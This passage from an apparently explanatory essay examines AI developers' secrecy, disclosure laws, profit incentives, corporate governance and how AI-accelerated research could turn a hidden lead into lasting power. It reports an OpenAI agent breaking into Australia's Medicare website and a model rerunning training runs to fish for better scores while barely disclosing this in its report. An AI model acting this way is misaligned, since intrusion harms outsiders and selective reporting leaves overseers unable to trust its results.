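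Later releases were often less open than earlier ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive models and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over several releases. A low score means that the documents don't answer the question properly, so a partial answer can count as nothing. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share that came from each, but the reports on later Llama models have no such list.

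Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers do publish nearly everything, including two that don't have to recover their costs from customers. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI scored 17 out of 24 for its latest OLMo model, and a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

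### Models the public has not seen

A company can hide a capability as well as a method, simply by not announcing it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

This is an informed guess, and he offers no data for it. GPT-4 is consistent with it, since OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, in March 2023, but one example is weak evidence. Competition has since made releases much more frequent, though that doesn't show that the delay has shrunk. A company could release a new model every month and still have finished each one six months before its release.

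If the guess of a three-to-nine-month delay before release still holds, most people are further behind than the public rankings suggest. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind the best public models, so the best downloadable models would be seven to thirteen months behind the best ones inside the leading companies.

Kokotajlo expects the delay to grow once AI systems can do most AI research, because a company could then use its best model to build better ones without telling anyone. He thinks the company's leaders would fear a public backlash and rivals racing to catch up, and might privately fear that a government would shut them down. The companies do not cite fear of regulation in their own answers. Kokotajlo also argues that training such systems in secret would be dangerous, though others think secrecy makes AI safer.

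By late 2026, people inside the leading companies were discussing whether to withhold the strongest models permanently. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning use by the company itself before or without a public release. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

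OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Mills doesn't name the employees, so readers can't judge how many people share these views or how senior they are. But neither company denied in its reply that the debate is taking place.

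A company that kept its best model to itself could still make money from it. Mills describes a proposal to offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics that draw on the model, without giving them the model itself. This would also protect well against imitators, who can learn from a model's answers only if they can ask it questions. A company could therefore make the same decision out of caution or commercial interest, and an outsider who saw only the decision couldn't tell the reason.

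### What gets out anyway

Secrets in this industry leak. Economists call it spillover when one developer's know-how reaches others, whether through papers, staff who change jobs, imitation or theft.

Employees take much of this knowledge with them when they change companies. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI before starting a competitor. California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a rival. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take documents or code, but she still remembers which experiments failed. This may be the most valuable thing she knows, because it saves her new employer from repeating them.

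Rivals can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with comparable results on many tests, and a paper on how it trained the model. OpenAI's secret had lasted about four months, slightly less than the company in the invented example would need to break even.

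Another route is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Any customer can collect answers, and although OpenAI's terms forbid using them to build a competing model, breaches are hard to detect. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. Distillation transfers a model's abilities much better than the methods used to build it, so a company that relies on it will find it easier to follow the leaders than to overtake them.

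The short lag of open-weight models suggests that, with all these leaks, secrecy about methods now keeps the leading companies ahead by months rather than years. That conclusion holds only for models that customers can use. If a company uses a model only internally, rivals can't distill it, and if the company also keeps quiet about what the model can do, they don't even learn what to imitate. They can still learn its methods from departing staff or through espionage.

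Secrecy may also work better against the public than against competitors. Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Most of Congress didn't know about it, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. Similarly, an AI company whose rivals learned its methods within months could still hide what its best model could do from voters and legislators. Step 3 of the argument concerns their oversight of AI companies.

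### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of two laws that now limit how much the companies can hide. Since it took effect on 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. When they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule addresses the practice of changing these documents without saying so, which *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days.

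SB 53 also covers some hidden models, since it requires large developers to send the state office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models. The public can't see these summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic, with revenue above $65 billion a year, takes in about every eight minutes.

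The European Union's AI Act requires more technical detail, but most of it goes only to officials. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and penalties followed a year later. A code of practice lists what companies should document, including their training data and computing use, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for German public offices. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. By the time of the 2025 index, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the full code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. The Act itself requires every developer to publish a summary of its training data, the subject on which companies have been most consistently silent. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores in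 later editions of the index.

The Act covers models that a company places on the European market, but its preamble largely exempts a model that the company uses only for its own internal processes. SB 53 has at least a partial rule for such models.

The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump at the White House, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, put a team in charge of preventing their models from breaking into other systems, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in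 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its suggestion that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

| | What companies produce | Who sees it | Models kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | The public, except for incident reports, which go to a state office | Risk summaries go to the state office |
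| **EU AI Act** | Technical documentation, summary of training data | Officials and business customers; the public sees the summary | Largely exempt if the use is purely internal |
| **White House accord** | Audit reports | A committee of the company's own board | The company's own controls and auditor |

Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports under the accord. The audits may still improve safety even if the public learns nothing from them, because an outside auditor could find problems that a company had missed or avoided looking for.

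In 2023, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. In 2025, eight of 13 companies, a partly different group, disclosed their measures in response to a specific question for the index.

Companies are even slower to volunteer bad news. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later the company published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare case.

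## Whether the profit motive makes developers less careful

When an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's Medicare, the Australian public bore the risk, while OpenAI stood to earn money from building better agents. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will accept too much risk of such harm, even if nobody there wishes anyone ill.

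Courts can reduce the problem by making a company pay for the damage it causes, but they can't collect more than the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this limit leaves a company with too little reason to be careful whenever it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn the company 10 and bring everyone else benefits worth 20, but it has a 1 percent chance of causing harm worth 5,000. The company can lose at most the 100 it owns, so its expected loss is 1 percent of 100, or 1, and it goes ahead. Society as a whole gains 30 but has an expected loss of 1 percent of 5,000, or 50. On average, the release leaves the company 9 better off and society 20 worse off.

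| Chance of harm | Society's expected loss | Worth it for society (gain of 30)? | Company's expected loss | Worth it for the company (gain of 10)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1% | 50 | No | 1 | Yes |
| 5% | 250 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 12% | 600 | No | 12 | No |

Society gains from the release only if the chance of harm is below 0.6 percent, but the company gains if it is anywhere below 10 percent. The same gap discourages precautions. A test that costs 5 and removes the danger would save society 50 on average but the company only 1, so the company won't pay for it.

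A richer company is more careful in this example. If it owned 1,500, it would expect to lose 15 and would hold the model back. A few large developers might therefore take more care than many small ones, which counts against the critics who want more developers. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Much of that value depends on expected future profits, so its owners could lose most of it in a disaster even if the victims received very little compensation. But *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the cost of Covid to the United States alone at more than ten times Anthropic's value.

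Heavier liability could also make a company too careful. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm, at a 0.4 percent risk it would expect to lose 20 and gain only 10. It would refuse a release that leaves society 10 better off, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Customers, insurers, staff and investors

Carelessness can cost a company money long before a court gets involved. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account wants an agent that won't leak the emails or empty the account. But customers mainly pay for protection from harm to themselves. Few would pay extra to make a model less useful to someone planning an attack on strangers.

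They also can't easily tell which developers are careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies' safety practices partly to make them easier to compare. It hopes the fear of a bad grade will offset competitive pressure to put profit first.

Insurers could encourage caution by charging careful developers less. They do this for drivers and factories, using long records of accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies they sell to businesses. An exclusion gives a developer no discount for being careful, but it leaves the developer to pay for more of its own mistakes.

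Staff may have more influence, because a leading developer can't easily replace them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), backed his comments. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he thought the risk from current models was low. In response, Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety policy.

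But employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board were also reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter how much the money mattered.

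Investors have been willing to buy shares in a company that promises to balance profit against other aims. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's legal duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Five months later the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock listing ever. Either investors valued the promise or they didn't expect it to cost them much.

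### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI started as a non-profit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion, so the cap did little to weaken the ordinary profit motive. It did more to discourage extreme gambles, since an investor who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a further, riskier attempt to win the whole market. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, when investors received ordinary shares.

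In 2023 the non-profit's board had full legal power over the company. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review found the cause to be a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the profit motive overrode caution, but it does show that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out.

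OpenAI later proposed ending the non-profit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the company changed this plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". The company's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it.

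The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions that OpenAI accepted:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
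- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The second condition is stricter than the rules for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade some safety for profit. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, which is where any dispute is to be settled under the memorandum.

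Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks they will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can vote on that board but not on the company's.

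In practice, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he names decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in if it disagrees.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors be cautious but does little to force them to be. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic also has no controlling non-profit for an attorney general to supervise.

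The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company's success. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

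The trust had less control over the board before the listing than these numbers suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The directors it had chosen by October were a co-founder of Netflix, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People with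 these backgrounds may be good at standing up to a chief executive, but they would depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model is.

It's unclear whether the board would decide what to do about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the filing requiring management to leave that decision to the board.

A stock listing usually puts managers under pressure from shareholders who want higher profits, but people who bought Anthropic's shares can't outvote the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Dissatisfied shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff it pays partly in shares.

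Anthropic's bills probably put more pressure on it to raise revenue than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed during its restructuring to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A trust or foundation can protect managers from investors who demand profit, but a company that has promised this much to its suppliers needs fast-growing sales whoever controls its board.

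### Meta, xAI and Google

At Meta, xAI and Google, no outside body has a legal duty to put safety first. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to the broker Webull, so he can replace directors who oppose him. He can therefore choose whether Meta puts safety ahead of profit and his other goals.

Elon Musk has extra votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. He set up xAI as a benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC found that it had dropped that status by May 2024. An owner who controls a company's votes can end its benefit corporation status at any time.

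Google DeepMind is an ordinary part of Google. Its leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule DeepMind's leaders on any release, though its other businesses would help it afford a delay.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule the head of the AI business |
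|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee on safety; the company's board on anything |
| **Anthropic** | The trust chooses four; the founders control the vote on three | The board |
| **Meta** | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Nobody against his will |
| **xAI** | SpaceX's shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | SpaceX's board, if it is willing to oppose Musk |
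| **Google DeepMind** | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the two Google founders hold a majority of votes | Alphabet's chief executive and board |

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to stop if its models became too dangerous. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

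Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. An executive told Time magazine, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also adds some duties, including regular risk reports, outside review and a public plan for safety work. These may help outsiders see the danger more clearly, but none automatically stops a training run.

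The stated reason is partly persuasive, because if one developer pauses, a less careful one might take the lead. But the company already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when stopping is expensive, so a promise that holds only if rivals also pause is much weaker than an unconditional one.

Anthropic's critics disagree about its motive. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, which suggests it would have dropped the pledge once it stopped helping sales. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone another reason to weaken their commitments. Even a sincere company might drop the pledge in such a cycle.

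### Grades for the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on published policies, research and disclosures. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

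Scores run from 0 to 4, like American college grades. No company scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The table compares some of these results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes |
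| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The top three scores rose slightly, although Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment between the two editions. Either the company improved elsewhere or that commitment counts for little in the index. None of the three companies with an F had answered the survey, so their grades partly reflect missing information, and a company that took great care in private could still score badly.

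Anthropic and OpenAI, which have special legal forms, ranked first and second, ahead of Google DeepMind, which has no such structure. But the legal form may be a sign of the founders' caution more than a cause of it, because founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose a restrictive one. DeepSeek's grade is also hard to explain by the profit motive alone, because the company has faced less pressure than its American rivals to earn money from its models. A Chinese hedge fund finances it, and it gives away its model weights.

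Every company did worst on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. One might expect this result if profit were the whole problem, because companies would then do especially badly on risks to outsiders. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre is a non-profit that had earlier warned that AI could cause human extinction. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the centre's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its scaling policy, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

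More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signers have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. The number of signers shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the charges need separate evidence.

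The second charge is a matter of record, and Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports the first. He writes that self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. The company would presumably say that it warns about the danger sincerely but can't avoid it alone.

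The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good", not of greed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company that believes it is the safest developer has a reason to race even if its owners take no profit.

### Caution that cost money

Developers have sometimes given up money or time to reduce a risk. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in summer 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company, while Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Waiting probably cost Anthropic a great deal, and it delayed the race by only a few months.

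OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model in the summer of 2025. The second delay was for extra safety tests, because the company couldn't take the weights back once people had downloaded them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

These decisions suggest that companies don't always put immediate sales first. The companies may still have had a longer-term commercial motive, because a disaster could ruin a company's reputation or lead to strict laws. Most of the delays were also short, and postponing a release by weeks is much weaker evidence of a company's priorities than cancelling a model it has already paid to train.

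### Separating profit from rivalry

Rivalry can make even a non-profit take risks. In the earlier example of a release with a 1 percent chance of harm, a non-profit that counted everyone's gains and losses would refuse to release, because the expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 30. But if a rival is about to release a similar model with a 2 percent chance of the same harm, and the non-profit can take the rival's place by releasing first, it will do so, because an expected loss of 50 is better than one of 100. Formal models of AI races give similar results. This reasoning depends on the non-profit being right that it is the safer of the two, and every developer is inclined to believe that about itself.

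Governments have hidden dangers and taken reckless risks without a profit motive. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers at one of its contractors had warned that the cold might damage the rocket seals. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The contractor's managers, who had a business to protect, had overruled their engineers, but only after NASA officials pressed them to reconsider, and NASA mainly had its schedule at stake.

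Studies of other industries have isolated each motive. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which usually want high returns within a few years. It estimated that the purchases raised short-term deaths among Medicare patients by about 10 percent. Most nursing homes already faced competitors and sought profit, so the result suggests that a stronger demand for profit caused the harm.

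*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) isolated the effect of rivalry instead. Across 28 million vehicle emissions tests, garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. Drivers want to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust, so the garages' incentives resemble those of an AI developer whose customers want a powerful model while strangers bear much of the risk. Neither study shows how large the effects are in AI, but together they make it likely that both motives matter.

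Google's change of course in the winter of 2022 is the nearest thing in AI to a test that separates the effect of competition from that of the profit motive. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't released it widely. CNBC reported that when employees asked that December why the company had no answer to ChatGPT, executives cited the risk to its reputation and said it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". By March 2023 Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. The company was seeking profit throughout, and at first the desire to protect its profits had made it careful. The main change was that a rival had released a chatbot. But ChatGPT's popularity also showed how many people wanted one, which raised the profit Google could expect, so the case doesn't completely separate competition from the profit motive.

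Better evidence would come from how companies handle precautions that cost money but don't slow development, such as promptly reporting an accident to its victims. If a company skips these, the need to keep up with competitors can't be the reason.

Lobbying is another way to test a company's motives. A law that binds every developer equally removes the fear of falling behind, so a company that worries about its rivals but doesn't object to caution itself should support it. If the Center for AI Safety is right that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, it would help to know which provisions Anthropic tried to remove. It might have had good reasons, since a bill can be badly written, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. But if a rule was well drafted, cheap to comply with and binding on all its main rivals, opposition would be hard to explain except by profit or a wish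 to avoid regulation.

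## How a hidden lead could become lasting power

In the autumn of 2026, about a month separated the three leading AI companies. A month's lead wins a company customers, but it gives the company hardly any power over people who don't want its products. Step 4 of the argument, that a lead brings wealth and power to whoever holds it, is convincing only if the lead lasts or grows and the company can turn better AI into control.

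### How a short lead can grow

Capability has no natural unit, but we can measure it here by how much research a company's AI systems can do in a day. If that amount doubles every T months for two companies, and one is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the leader's systems can do 2^(3/T) times as much research per day as the rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
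|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

An intelligence explosion could take both companies from the top row to the bottom one. The rival would still be only three months behind, but the leader's advantage would grow from 19 percent to a factor of eight.

The table assumes that the gap in time stays the same. In practice the leader might use its better AI to pull further ahead, while rivals might catch up through spillover. A simple model includes both. Let g be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the rival's, so that g is zero when they are level. Each month the leader's faster progress adds a to the gap, and spillover removes a fraction d of it:

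change in g per month = a − d × g

The gap stops changing when d × g equals a, which means g is a/d and the leader is exp(a/d) times as capable as its rival. If a is 0.2, a leader that nobody copied would gain about 22 percent on its rival every month. With the same a, the leader ends up 1.6 times as capable as its rival when d is 0.4 and 7.4 times as capable when d is 0.1.

The leader is equally good at research in both cases; only the leaks differ. Secrecy lowers d. A company that stops publishing, keeps its best model away from customers who might copy its answers, and persuades its staff to stay can multiply its lead without discovering anything new. But when d is 0.1, the gap takes about seven months to get halfway to its final size, and outsiders may notice in the meantime.

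If better AI also speeds up research, the leader's monthly gain, a, grows with the gap, g. Suppose a is 0.2 plus another 0.2 for every unit of g. If the rate at which rivals copy, d, is 0.4, the gap still settles, with the leader 2.7 times as capable as its rivals. If d is 0.1, the gap keeps growing, because the leader gains from its better AI faster than its rivals can copy. By slowing copying, secrecy might therefore determine whether the lead levels off before the leader reaches a physical limit.

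These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured a or d for the AI industry, and d probably changes from month to month as people switch jobs and companies release models.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best outside look at a leading company's research so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

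The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's researchers guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, though they were very unsure.

If capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes a company 1.41 times as capable as its nearest rival, up from 1.19 times. That is a real increase, but the advantage is still far below a factor of eight.

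The bigger worry is that each speed-up will lead to another. Suppose a year's worth of progress now takes six months, the next year's worth takes three, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. All these steps together would never take more than twelve months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers this kind of compounding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year.

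Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, the company must see or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

Whether the speed-up compounds depends on what would slow it down, and public evidence is thinnest on this point. METR reported no clear bottleneck, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential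 information that could accelerate other AI developers".

In terms of the model, Anthropic was trying to keep d low. It had good commercial reasons, and someone worried about a race might have made the same cuts. But the public and most legislators now have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust.

### What AI researchers still can't do

Tests of whole research projects have produced much less dramatic results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips and asked them to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

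On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human method. Its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report. A company that used models like these as researchers would have to check all their work.

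Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, and it still did worse than the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both attempts.

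METR's tests, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed a similar weakness. Models kept improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

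AI can double the pace of research without being able to replace researchers. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, a project that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56, so she works 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a similar model to explain why producing much more code need not speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. If they are right that people can shift their effort to whatever AI does best, the limit is higher.

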